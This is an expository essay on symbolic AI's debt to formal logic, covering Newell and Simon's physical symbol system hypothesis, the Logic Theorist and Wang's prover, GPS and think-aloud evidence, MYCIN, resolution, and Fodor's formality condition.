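Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) give the sentence a more important role. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, they write that Newell and Simon "motivated the physical symbol system hypothesis by this claim," and then quote it. They argue that symbols in the resulting programs became discrete items manipulated by formal rules, and that symbolic AI inherited this approach. They object that human mathematicians rely on meaning when they reason.

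The lecture gives good evidence for part of this reading. Newell and Simon described formal logic as the root of their hypothesis and counted setting meaning aside as progress. Near the end, they said that thought had seemed "wholly intangible and ineffable" until formal logic "interpreted it as the manipulation of formal tokens." They presented this interpretation as an achievement, and it is close to the reasoning claim.

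In one of Newell and Simon's examples, a program solves 5x + 3 = 2x + 9 by comparing the equation with the form that a solution must have, x = some number. It finds an unwanted 2x on the right and subtracts it from both sides, leaving 3x + 3 = 9. It removes the unwanted 3 in the same way and then divides by 3 to get x = 2. Differences in form guide every step. The program does not have to know what an equation is, although its designer had to know that these steps leave the solution unchanged.

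But the claim that the sentence motivated the hypothesis leaves out what Newell and Simon said next. They treated the lack of designation in the early systems as a gap that list processing filled, and in their closing summary they named the ability to designate as the most important property of the patterns in a symbol system. They also did not think that rules for legal moves could explain intelligence. They observed that a chess program can easily generate legal moves, but that nobody knew how to generate only winning ones. They wrote that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next." They expected expert performance to require large stores of what they called semantic information, such as the roughly 50,000 patterns of pieces that a chess master may recognize. "Semantic" here means knowledge about the task, which is not a theory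 of what symbols stand for but is much more than the rules of a game.

Earlier in their paper, Santoro and colleagues discuss the definition of symbols as patterns that designate. They conclude that Newell and Simon agreed with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that a symbol is something physical with an arbitrary meaning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the view that the hypothesis rests on meaningless tokens.

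They also cite as evidence Newell's longer account of the subject, *Physical symbol systems* (1980), in which they say that he "advocated for purely syntactic manipulations." Designation is central to that paper too. In *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, Augusto (2021) quotes Newell's revised definition, under which X designates Y for a particular process if the process, when given X, behaves in a way that depends on Y. Newell allowed Y to be in the external world as well as in the machine's memory. Later, in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) used the phrase "having semantics" to describe systems that represent their external world.

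Both descriptions of Newell can be true. A computer changes expressions according to their shape and arrangement, because nothing else about them can affect its circuits. They may still be connected to objects in a way that makes the changes useful. Santoro and colleagues are therefore right that the processes are syntactic, but it does not follow that Newell or Simon thought the symbols were meaningless. Newell and Simon took the idea of a mechanical process working on tokens from the formal logic of the first stage, and they added designation because they thought that idea was incomplete.

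The simpler reading is still in use. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "locating intelligence in the rule-governed manipulation of symbols," and then raises the symbol grounding problem of how symbols could have meaning for the system itself. That is a fair question to put to Newell and Simon, but the description omits designation, their attempt to answer it.

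### Whether access amounts to meaning

Defining designation as access is practical because anyone can check whether an address leads to a list by following it, without having to imagine a small person inside the machine who understands the address. Newell and Simon claimed that this relation underlies meaning, which is weaker than claiming that it is all there is to meaning.

In the list example, the address 20 gives the program access to the formula ~A, but not to what the formula means, which is that A is false. A program could store the whole proof of Proposition 2.01 in lists, with every address designating something, and have no access to the truth or falsehood of any proposition. A game formalist could run this program and still believe that logic is a game of meaningless tokens. List processing therefore connected expressions with other expressions inside the machine, but it did not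 restore the meaning that the symbol game had removed from logic.

Newell's 1980 version extends designation beyond the machine, which makes it look much more like meaning. According to the passage Augusto quotes, a system can create an expression that depends on some entity and later use it to behave in a way that depends on that entity. For example, a robot might see a closed door, store the expression DOOR SHUT, and take another route an hour later. Its route depends on the door even though the robot can no longer see it.

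The definition of designation still doesn't account for error. Suppose the door was open, but a shadow in the camera image caused the robot to store DOOR SHUT. We would call that a false statement about the door. But the stored expression, and therefore the robot's route, depended on the shadow, so the definition gives us no reason to say that the expression was about the door. A defender could answer that expressions of this type usually depend on doors, and that one mistake does not change what they designate. That reply is reasonable, but it adds a standard of normal working that neither definition contains.

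Numbers raise a different problem, because no machine can affect the number seven, and what a machine does may depend only on the numerals in its memory, not on the number itself. Frege would have said that numerals designate numbers, while a game formalist would say that there are only numerals and rules. The definition of designation does not help to decide between these views, so it has little bearing on the claim that logic is a game of meaningless tokens.

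Following Peirce, Santoro and colleagues hold that a symbol means something to someone, and that its meaning rests on an agreement rather than on access. A flag stands for a particular country only because people treat it that way. They also report a complaint by the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that the concept of a symbol becomes empty if anything that designates counts as one. The complaint is serious for the claim about necessity, which becomes easier to defend but less informative as more things count as symbols. The five further requirements partly protect the hypothesis, since they rule out the thermostat.

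In the abstract of *Physical symbol systems*, Newell wrote that his notion of a symbol was internal to his concept of a symbol system, so it was a further hypothesis that this notion included the symbols people use every day. If that further hypothesis is false, access is not enough for the kind of meaning that words have. The physical symbol system hypothesis could still be true, because it requires only that an intelligent system have symbols that designate in Newell and Simon's sense.

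## Newell and Simon's evidence from programs and from people thinking aloud

Newell and Simon tested their hypothesis by building programs to find out whether a physical symbol system is sufficient for intelligence, and by studying people to find out whether one is necessary. They only outlined this evidence in the lecture, where they used the hypothesis mainly as an example of empirical research. Many of their tests used formal logic, so the results also bear on the claim that good reasoning can work by the shapes of symbols alone.

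### How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

Newell, Simon and Shaw designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. In their 1957 paper *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine*, they explained that the letters in such theorems normally stand for sentences, but that the program treated the system as "a purely formal mathematics" and they no longer needed the interpretation. The Logic Theorist therefore tested the reasoning claim fairly directly, at least for machines and one small area of logic.

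The program worked backwards from the formula it had to prove. It had a list of axioms and earlier theorems, and four methods for connecting the goal to something on the list:

- **Substitution.** Find a listed theorem that becomes the goal when expressions replace its letters. The program could also exchange ~X ∨ Y and X ⊃ Y while comparing the two. If it found a match, the proof was finished.
- **Detachment.** Find a theorem X ⊃ Y whose right-hand side becomes the goal by substitution. X is then the new goal, because X and X ⊃ Y together give Y.
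- **Forward chaining.** If the goal is X ⊃ Z, find a theorem X ⊃ Y and make Y ⊃ Z the new goal.
- **Backward chaining.** If the goal is X ⊃ Z, find a theorem Y ⊃ Z and make X ⊃ Y the new goal.

Proposition 2.45, ~(p ∨ q) ⊃ ~p, shows how detachment works. No earlier theorem turns into this formula by substitution alone. But Proposition 2.16 is (A ⊃ B) ⊃ (~B ⊃ ~A), and replacing A with p and B with p ∨ q turns its right-hand side into Proposition 2.45 and its left-hand side into p ⊃ (p ∨ q), which becomes the new goal. That formula is Proposition 2.2, so substitution completes the proof.

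Chaining can prove p ⊃ p. Proposition 2.07, p ⊃ (p ∨ p), has the same left side as the goal, so forward chaining leaves (p ∨ p) ⊃ p as the new goal, which is an axiom. *Principia* has no separate rule for chaining, but Moews and Shrager point out that its early theorems 2.05 and 2.06 justify the step.

If substitution failed on a new goal, the program kept that goal on a list and later applied the other methods to it, which produced further goals, so their number could grow quickly. To save time, the program first compared rough descriptions of formulas, such as how many different letters they contained and how deeply their parts were nested, and ignored theorems that looked too different from the goal. These tests used only the formulas' shape, and they were heuristics because they sometimes rejected a theorem that would have helped.

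### What the Logic Theorist proved

People ran the Logic Theorist before any computer did. Simon's wife and children and some graduate students each played one component of the program by following written instructions. They could have done this without knowing any logic, so the exercise was a small demonstration that the instructions needed no interpretation. The first machine proof came in August 1956, on the JOHNNIAC computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California.

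Newell, Shaw and Simon then gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order, and it proved 38 of them. It took about 10 seconds to prove 2.01, the reductio theorem with the four-line proof, and about 12 minutes to prove 2.45. After about 23 minutes, it gave up on 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), which only moves a pair of brackets. Anyone who knows that ∨ means "at least one of these is true" can see that the brackets make no difference. But seeing that the theorem is true is easier than deriving it from *Principia*'s axioms, so a person who sees it might still not find the proof.

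The program also had help, because for each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. The proof of 2.45 above, for example, depends on 2.16, which the 1956 version of the program could not prove when Moews and Shrager ran it.

Their rerun used the original published instructions, which no computer had executed before. After correcting misprints and several bugs, they got 40 proofs out of 52, close to the 38 that Newell, Shaw and Simon reported for the slightly later version. One bug made the program keep replacing a letter with an expression that contained the same letter, so it never stopped. The published program could report that it had found a proof but could not print it, so Moews wrote extra code to collect the steps.

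A version that Einar Stefferud published in 1963 for teaching did worse, with 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. One of the doubtful proofs was for 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, a theorem that the original designers had said the Logic Theorist could not prove. Stefferud's program derived it using a faulty chaining rule. The rule correctly gave q ∨ s from q ∨ r and r ⊃ s, but it also allowed the same step with any other connective in place of ∨, including "if and only if." If q and r are false and s is true, then "q if and only if r" and r ⊃ s are both true, but "q if and only if s" is false. The program applied the faulty rule in the same way as a correct one. To find out that such a rule is wrong, somebody has to consider what the connectives mean or compare it with rules already known to be sound.

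Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to show that the program's selectivity mattered, so they compared the program with an exhaustive search. They named this search the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. The algorithm starts from the axioms and generates every one-step proof, then every two-step proof and so on, until it proves the desired theorem.

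The algorithm would find 2.01 among its first 42 theorems, but its first thousand would include only six of the sixty or so theorems in the chapter. The three men guessed that it might have to generate a hundred million proofs to cover the whole chapter, which they estimated would take hundreds of thousands of years at the computer speeds of the time. These were rough guesses, but the contrast with 38 theorems in an afternoon or two of computing was so large that it would remain even if the guesses were far off.

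So rules of thumb about the shape of formulas can guide a search for proofs, as well as ensure that each step is valid. This supports the reasoning claim, but only within a narrow area. The program also found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*, and Simon reported that Russell was delighted with it.

### Wang's faster program

The logician Hao Wang thought that the British Museum algorithm was too weak a standard of comparison. In the summer of 1958 he wrote three theorem-proving programs for an IBM 704 computer and reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). One of the programs proved all 52 theorems.

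| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proof in about 12 minutes | proof in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | no proof after about 23 minutes | proof in about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems | 38 proofs | 52 proofs in under 5 minutes |

The two programs ran on different computers, so we can't compare the methods exactly by their times. But Wang's program spent most of its five minutes reading in the theorems and printing the proofs, and less than half a minute proving them.

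Wang's method takes a formula apart instead of searching for theorems that resemble it. Each line has an arrow with a list of formulas on either side, and a line is true if some formula on the left is false or some formula on the right is true. The program finds the first connective and removes it by a fixed rule. This is its proof of 2.45:

| Line | What the program does |
|---|---|
| ~(P ∨ Q) → ~P | start, with an arrow in place of the main ⊃ |
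| → ~P, P ∨ Q | remove ~ on the left by moving its formula to the right |
| P → P ∨ Q | remove ~ on the right by moving its formula to the left |
| P → P, Q | replace ∨ on the right with a comma |

In the last line, P is on both sides of the arrow. If P is false, something on the left is false, and if P is true, something on the right is true, so the line is true either way. The program only has to check whether a letter appears on both sides.

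The same method rejects formulas that are not theorems. For (P ∨ Q) ⊃ P, the program starts with P ∨ Q → P and splits it into two lines, P → P and Q → P. No letter occurs on both sides of the second line, so the formula fails, and the line also gives the values that make it false, Q true and P false. The Logic Theorist could never establish that a formula was not a theorem, because it could only search for a proof until it ran out of time or memory.

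Wang compared proving theorems like these to killing a chicken, which doesn't require a butcher's knife, and wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife." They had rejected standard methods such as truth tables because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang could not see why the proofs his program printed were less acceptable.

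He was right that the British Museum algorithm is a poor standard of comparison, because a search can beat such a slow method without being a good way to prove theorems. But in the abstract of their 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program as part of research into complex information-processing systems and described its heuristics as similar to those observed in human problem solving. They were not mainly trying to prove theorems quickly. A faster algorithm does not refute a theory of how people think, just as a pocket calculator does not refute a theory of how children do long division. It does show that success at proving theorems is weak evidence for such a theory, because a method that nobody thought was human did better.

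Wang's results support the reasoning claim for machines more strongly than the Logic Theorist does. His program proved every theorem using only the shapes of the symbols, with no trial and error in choosing steps. But the case for its rules did depend on meaning. Wang wrote that anyone who reflects on what the connectives mean can see that the rules are correct, and he also proved that they yield all the valid formulas and no others. Because he had established this in advance, the program could apply the rules without checking whether formulas were true.

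Wang did not expect this to work as well everywhere, because the propositional logic in these theorems has a procedure that settles every case, while the wider logic of "all" and "some" has none. An unfinished version of his program still proved about 85 percent of more than 150 theorems from *Principia* in that wider logic in about an hour, because all of them belonged to a part of it with such a procedure. Wang hoped that machines could succeed by what he called "buying originality with plodding," making up for a lack of insight with persistence.

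In one experiment, Wang had a program form propositions from the basic symbols, test them, and keep only the nontrivial theorems. It went through about 14,000 propositions in an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems, far too many to be useful. Wang attributed this to the crude principles he had given it to recognize trivial theorems. Finer principles might have done better, but the result shows that proving theorems by shape and choosing theorems worth proving are separate abilities, and a mathematician needs both.

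Fifteen years later, Newell and Simon gave their own account of the dispute over heuristics. They said that researchers with a background in logic had resisted selective methods when nobody could prove that the methods would find every proof, but began to adopt such methods as their own searches kept growing out of control. One of these methods, the set-of-support strategy, works backwards from the goal. Their account is a reasonable defence of heuristics in harder areas, where no efficient procedure like Wang's is available.

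### Gelernter's diagram

Herbert Gelernter of IBM built a program that proved theorems in school geometry, and described it in 1959. It worked backwards like the Logic Theorist, but it also stored a diagram as a list of coordinates. Before trying to prove a new goal, it checked whether the goal was true in the diagram, and dropped it if it was false.

For example, suppose a triangle has corners A, B and C, with AB equal to AC, and the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Its diagram might put A at (0, 3), B at (−2, 0) and C at (2, 0). One route to a proof requires AB and BC to be equal. In the diagram, AB is about 3.6 units long and BC is 4, so the program can abandon that route. Another route uses the midpoint D of BC and requires the triangles ABD and ACD to be congruent (the same shape and size). They are congruent in the diagram, so this is worth trying to prove.

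The diagram is a model in the logical sense, since it is an interpretation under which the theorem's assumptions are true. Anything that follows from those assumptions must also be true in the diagram, so a goal that is false in the diagram cannot follow from them. But a goal can be true in the diagram without following from the assumptions. In a carelessly chosen diagram, for example, two lines might happen to be equal although nothing in the theorem requires it. The program therefore needed a proof even for goals that passed the test.

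In *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, Reiter (1972) took Gelernter's machine as the prototype for a general approach. He separated its syntactic part from its semantic part, extended the approach to other kinds of formulas and models, and argued that theorem provers should also use models to make inferences.

Whether the geometry program counts against the reasoning claim depends on what "shape alone" covers. If it covers every pattern in the computer's memory, including the diagram's coordinates, then Gelernter's program operated on shape alone, but so does every program on a digital computer, and the claim is true of machines whatever they do. The more interesting reading is that a reasoner needs only the formulas and the rules for transforming them. Gelernter's program also used a diagram, one of the things the formulas could be about, to decide which formulas were worth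 pursuing. Its final proof could still pass a check that ignored the diagram.

### The mutilated checkerboard

The lecture contains a puzzle that is hard for reasons none of these programs dealt with. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 tiles can cover them.

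Someone could try every arrangement of tiles, but Newell and Simon thought this would take "(literally) heavenly patience." A much shorter argument uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles would cover 31 of each and therefore cannot cover the damaged board.

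Newell and Simon used the puzzle to show that a good choice of representation can make search unnecessary. A program that describes the board only as positions and tiles does not represent colour. It could follow the short argument if somebody added the colours, and it could check a formal version line by line, but to find the argument itself it would need to come up with the idea of using colour. They suggested that finding this idea might itself be a search through possible representations instead of possible tilings. They admitted that this was "largely unexplored territory," and that nobody knew the laws governing it.

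Their suggestion keeps the puzzle within their theory but does not yet explain how anyone solves it. To search through representations, a program needs a way to generate them and a way to tell which are promising. For now, the puzzle limits what the early programs showed, because they searched well in a space their designers had chosen, and choosing the space can be most of the problem.

Simon and Craig Kaplan later studied people working on this puzzle. Their 1990 paper *In Search of Insight* describes giving some participants a board without colours and others a board on which the words "bread" and "butter" alternated from square to square. The second group solved the problem faster and with fewer hints. The two boards pose the same mathematical problem, but the familiar pair of words draws attention to the fact that every tile covers one of each. One participant with a science background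 spent 18 hours on the problem without solving it. Simon and Kaplan interpreted people's attempts as a search for a representation, guided by what they noticed. The results fit Newell and Simon's suggestion, but they also show that something other than the problem's formal structure helped people solve it.

### A logic task without meanings

A program can prove theorems in a way no person would, so Newell and Simon needed other evidence about human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed treating a program as a theory of the person. Such a theory makes detailed predictions, including which problems the person will solve and how long each will take relative to the others. It also predicts broad similarities in how one person tackles different problems. At that point, they had only qualitative evidence that people resembled the Logic Theorist.

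For closer comparisons, they used a task the psychologists Omar Khayyam Moore and Scarvia Anderson had introduced in 1954. Participants saw one logical expression and had to turn it into another by applying rules from a printed list. Nobody explained what the symbols meant. Participants called them by their shapes, such as "horseshoe" for ⊃, "wedge" for ∨, "dot" for · (which means "and") and "tilde" for ~. They talked aloud throughout, and an experimenter wrote down each new expression.

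Newell and Simon analysed one such record in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). GPS, the General Problem Solver, was their successor to the Logic Theorist. The student in the record had to change

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

into

~(~Q · P)

The student mainly considered these rules:

- Rule 6 exchanges A ⊃ B and ~A ∨ B.
- Rule 7 exchanges (A ∨ B) · (A ∨ C) and A ∨ (B · C).
- Rule 8 allows someone who has A · B to keep only A or only B.

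GPS used means-ends analysis on the same problem. According to *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026), Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed this method by generalizing the Logic Theorist's, and they thought it was a core skill of human thinking. Simon's summary of it begins: "Given the present and desired objects, find a difference between them." The program then looks for a rule that affects that kind of difference and tries to apply it. If the rule does not fit, the program sets a new goal of changing the expression until the rule fits.

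GPS therefore moves between types of goal. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces part of the flow chart, which includes the goals of transforming one object into another and applying an operator to an object. Another type of goal is to reduce a particular difference. The designers gave GPS a table that linked each type of difference, such as a missing letter or a wrong connective, to the rules that could change it.

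The record and the program ran in parallel for a while.

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Considers rule 8 to drop one side, but sees that this would lose P or Q | Finds that R is in the first expression but not in the target, tries rule 8, and rejects each result because a letter is missing |
| Wants to "get rid of the horseshoe" in both brackets, and applies rule 6 to both in order to use rule 7 | Tries rule 7, finds ⊃ where the rule needs ∨, and applies rule 6 to one bracket at a time |
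| Finds that rule 7 almost fits, except that one R needs a tilde | Finds a difference in sign between ~R and R, and makes a goal of removing it |
| Decides that it would have been better to change only the left bracket, and goes back | Has no equivalent step |

The student's complaint about the tilde is the best evidence in the table. After rule 6, the expression is (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q). Rule 7 applies only if both brackets start with the same expression, but one starts with ~R and the other with R. The student noticed this difference and looked for a rule that would remove it, as means-ends analysis predicts. A person who tried rules at random, or who recognized the answer, would not have made this complaint.

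The student also differed from GPS, handling both brackets together and going back to correct an earlier choice, which GPS at that time could not do. Newell and Simon treated such mismatches as reasons to improve the program. This is normal in science, but the theory becomes hard to test if every mismatch leads to a change in the program. They stated in the lecture that many of the basic ideas in GPS came from careful analysis of people thinking aloud, so a match between GPS and another record of this kind partly results from how GPS was designed. Testing the unchanged program against new people and new types of problem would give better evidence.

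### What the task leaves out

The student soon got stuck, although the problem is easy for someone who can read the symbols. Let R mean that it is raining, P that the family is out on a picnic, and Q that the house is quiet. The first expression means that if it is raining, there is no picnic, and if it is not raining, the house is quiet. The target means that there is never a picnic while the house is noisy. This follows because if there is a picnic, it cannot be raining, so the house must be quiet.

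The same thought leads to a formal solution. R ⊃ ~P can be rewritten as P ⊃ ~R, which combines with ~R ⊃ Q to give P ⊃ Q. A few small changes then produce the target. Someone who understood the symbols would have had a reason to start by rewriting the first bracket, but the student could see only shapes and had spent the time trying to make rule 7 fit.

Moore and Anderson had a good reason for leaving out the meaning. Participants who know different amounts about a subject are hard to compare, and unfamiliar symbols reduce that difference. The task also suited a program like GPS, which had no knowledge of anything outside it. But participants who aren't told what the symbols mean have to work with their shapes. The results show that people can do this, and that they use differences between shapes, but not whether they reason this way when they know what the symbols mean.

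So Newell and Simon's logic records support a weaker claim than the reasoning claim, namely that people can search for proofs by the shapes of the symbols when they have nothing else to go on. Frege had already granted this when he imagined a person finding one of his proofs without knowing what the signs meant, though he expected that to be harder than finding it with their meanings known. One student's difficulties cannot establish how much harder it is. To find out, experimenters have to vary what the symbols mean while keeping their logical form the same.

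Newell and Simon did study problems with more content. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), which also covers chess, they analysed people solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. One student began with the column on the right. Since 5 + 5 is 10, T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The next column then adds up to L + L + 1, so the student concluded that R, the last digit of that sum, had to be odd.

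The student inferred that R is odd from the fact that doubling a number and adding 1 always gives an odd result. Nothing about the shape of the letter R shows this, so the inference is not shape-matching in any ordinary sense. Newell and Simon could still model it with a program by giving the program a rule about odd and even numbers. The puzzle therefore supports their hypothesis, which allows symbols to designate and programs to contain knowledge, better than it supports the reasoning claim. Whether a symbol system that uses facts about a subject is using only shape depends again on whether those stored facts count as part of the shape.

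### Whether people can report how they think

All the human evidence in these studies also depends on what people said. Psychologists had distrusted such reports since the early twentieth century, when observers trained to describe their own minds disagreed about what they found there. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson renewed the criticism in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked to explain a judgment, they often give a plausible theory instead of a memory.

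In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People could get hold of both by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most did not mention the moving cord when he asked how they got the idea. One of them, a psychology professor, credited an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

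Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which they later expanded into a book. They agreed that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable, but distinguished explaining one's thoughts afterwards from saying them as they occur. On their account, people can report what they are currently paying attention to, but not what they never attended to, and when asked why they did something, they have to work out an answer. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, and may never have thought about the position of the stockings. The student with the logic problem was not answering a question about causes when complaining about a missing tilde.

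This reply deals with much of the criticism. It also predicts that talking aloud should slow people down but not otherwise change how well they do, whereas having to explain themselves might. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in 2011 by combining the results of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. They found that plain thinking aloud did not change people's accuracy, but instructions to explain or describe their thinking did. Problems that depend on a sudden insight may be an exception. Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at such problems, but not at problems they could solve step by step.

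Ericsson and Simon's defence also limits what the records can show. If people can report only what they attend to, the records are good evidence of which goals and expressions someone was considering, but poor evidence of how the next idea came to mind. Maier's experiment and the mutilated checkerboard both concern how ideas come to mind. After failing to fix the tilde, the student looked through the rules again, sighed, and admitted to being lost. Means-ends analysis explains the search up to that point, but the record can't show what was happening during the silence.

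## What symbolic AI took from formal logic, and how its systems fared

Symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, took two things from formal logic. Newell and Simon took the idea of rules that apply to expressions according to their shape, and used heuristics to choose which rule to apply. John McCarthy, the creator of LISP, also wanted to keep the language of logic, so that a program could store facts about the world as formulas and deduce from them what to do. Computers in both traditions handled symbols by shape alone, but their designers disagreed about how much of a machine's reasoning should be deduction.

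### Production rules and expert systems

A production rule pairs a condition with an action. When the condition matches something in the program's memory, the program carries out the action. The name comes from Emil Post, who described formal systems in the 1940s as sets of "productions" for turning strings of symbols into other strings. Newell and Simon used production rules in *Human Problem Solving* as a theory of how people think. Other researchers used them to build expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task.

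One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It had about 450 rules. One of them amounts to this in English:

- If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a certain laboratory stain, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions gave an identity, then tried to establish their conditions using other rules. If no rule helped, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

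The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale where 1 means certain. MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the laboratory was 0.8 sure of the organism's shape and certain of the other conditions, the certainty for *Bacteroides* was 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second rule that supported the same conclusion at 0.5 would add half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, giving 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

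Applying MYCIN's rule for identifying *Bacteroides* looks much like detachment, the move from X and X ⊃ Y to Y. Both steps are mechanical, but detachment never leads from truths to a falsehood, whereas an organism that meets all three of the rule's conditions may still not be *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN still did well in a 1979 trial. Victor Yu and colleagues collected treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several others. Eight outside experts rated the plans without knowing which came from a computer. They judged MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65 percent of ratings, against 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the individual specialists. Each received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings. The trial shows that MYCIN matched specialists on this task, but not that it surpassed them.

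Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, but other expert systems were used in practice. From 1980, the Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. Histories of the field commonly report that it had processed about 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy.

Newell pursued a more general system, Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In Soar, production rules propose steps in a search. If the rules do not determine which step to take, Soar makes resolving the deadlock a new goal, then stores the result as a new rule so that the same deadlock does not recur. Soar combines the heuristic search of the General Problem Solver with a way of learning from experience.

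### Logic as a language for facts

McCarthy proposed a different kind of program, the Advice Taker, in 1958. It would store sentences such as "I am at my desk," "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home," along with general rules about walking and driving. From these it would deduce that someone who wants to reach the airport should first walk to the car. People would be able to improve it by giving it new facts, without rewriting it.

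Such a program needs an efficient way to make deductions. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, which needs only one rule of inference:

From X ∨ Y and ~X ∨ Z, write Y ∨ Z.

The rule preserves truth. If X is true, the second formula makes Z true, and if X is false, the first makes Y true.

A puzzle from Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, shows how resolution works. Blocks A, B and C stand in a row. A is green, C is blue, and nobody has told us the colour of B. Is there a green block next to one that is not green? To prove that there is, a program adds the opposite claim to its facts and looks for a contradiction. The opposite claim is that, for any blocks x and y,

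~Next(x, y) ∨ ~Green(x) ∨ Green(y)

In words, either x is not next to y, or x is not green, or y is green. First, the program compares this with the fact Next(A, B). Putting A for x and B for y turns the first part into ~Next(A, B), the opposite of the fact. The program strikes out both and keeps the rest, which is line 1 below.

| Line | Formula | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ~Green(A) ∨ Green(B) | opposite claim and Next(A, B) |
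| 2 | Green(B) | line 1 and Green(A) |
| 3 | ~Green(B) ∨ Green(C) | opposite claim and Next(B, C) |
| 4 | Green(C) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | contradiction | line 4 and ~Green(C) |

The opposite claim is therefore false, and the answer is yes. Line 2 does not prove that B is green, because it depends on the claim that the program then refuted. A person would more likely consider both possibilities. If B is green, it is next to C, which is not green, and if B is not green, it is next to A, which is green.

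Researchers in the late 1960s hoped that resolution would serve as a general reasoning engine. Newell (1980) recalled in *The Knowledge Level* that within about five years they saw it could not prove theorems people find hard or plan well for robots. The number of possible steps grew at least exponentially with the number of formulas describing the problem. If each new formula doubles the search, for example, ten more make it about a thousand times longer.

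Faster computers would have helped only a little. Moore gives a rule that x is less than y if x + 1 is less than y. A program working backwards to prove 9 < 5 will try to prove 10 < 5, then 11 < 5, and so on forever. Working forwards from 3 < 7, the same rule yields 2 < 7, 1 < 7 and 0 < 7, then stops if the numbers start at 0. Many early programs used every rule backwards to make sure that each step was relevant to the goal. Moore concluded that they failed because they lacked control over the search, not because they used logic. One remedy was to write some rules with a forward arrow and others with a backward one. The rule's form shows that the backward chain is endless, so this failure counts against using one strategy for every formula, but not against manipulating formulas by their shape.

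The amount of computation that logical reasoning requires remained a serious objection to logic as a theory of human thought. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a 1988 paper in which Hector Levesque found it unlikely, for this reason, that logic underlies everyday thinking. People can easily answer whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, although they have never seen one try and cannot simply remember the answer.

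### How rules about shape can respect meaning

In 1980 the philosopher Jerry Fodor stated the principle behind both kinds of program, which he called the formality condition. On his view, mental processes are computations on representations, and they can respond only to the formal properties of those representations, not to what the representations refer to or whether they are true. Syntactic operations count as formal because, Fodor wrote, "being syntactic is a way of not being semantic." "Formal" is slightly wider than "syntactic," since rotating a mental image might be formal but not syntactic.

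Fodor's theory requires thoughts to have meaning, because we explain people's actions by what they believe and want. His condition concerns only what can make a difference inside the mind. The robot that stored DOOR SHUT because of a shadow takes the same detour as one that saw a closed door, because both stored the same expression.

John Haugeland, another philosopher, explained how a process that doesn't use meaning could still produce sensible behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), he described a computer as an interpreted automatic formal system. It is a formal system because it manipulates tokens by rules, automatic because it makes the moves itself, and interpreted because its tokens stand for something. His motto, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself," meant that if the tokens are manipulated according to the rules, the results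 will also make sense under their interpretation.

The motto holds for truth provided that the rules preserve truth under the chosen interpretation and the starting expressions are true of the situation they describe. MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* does not preserve truth, which is why MYCIN's conclusions carried certainty factors rather than a guarantee of truth.

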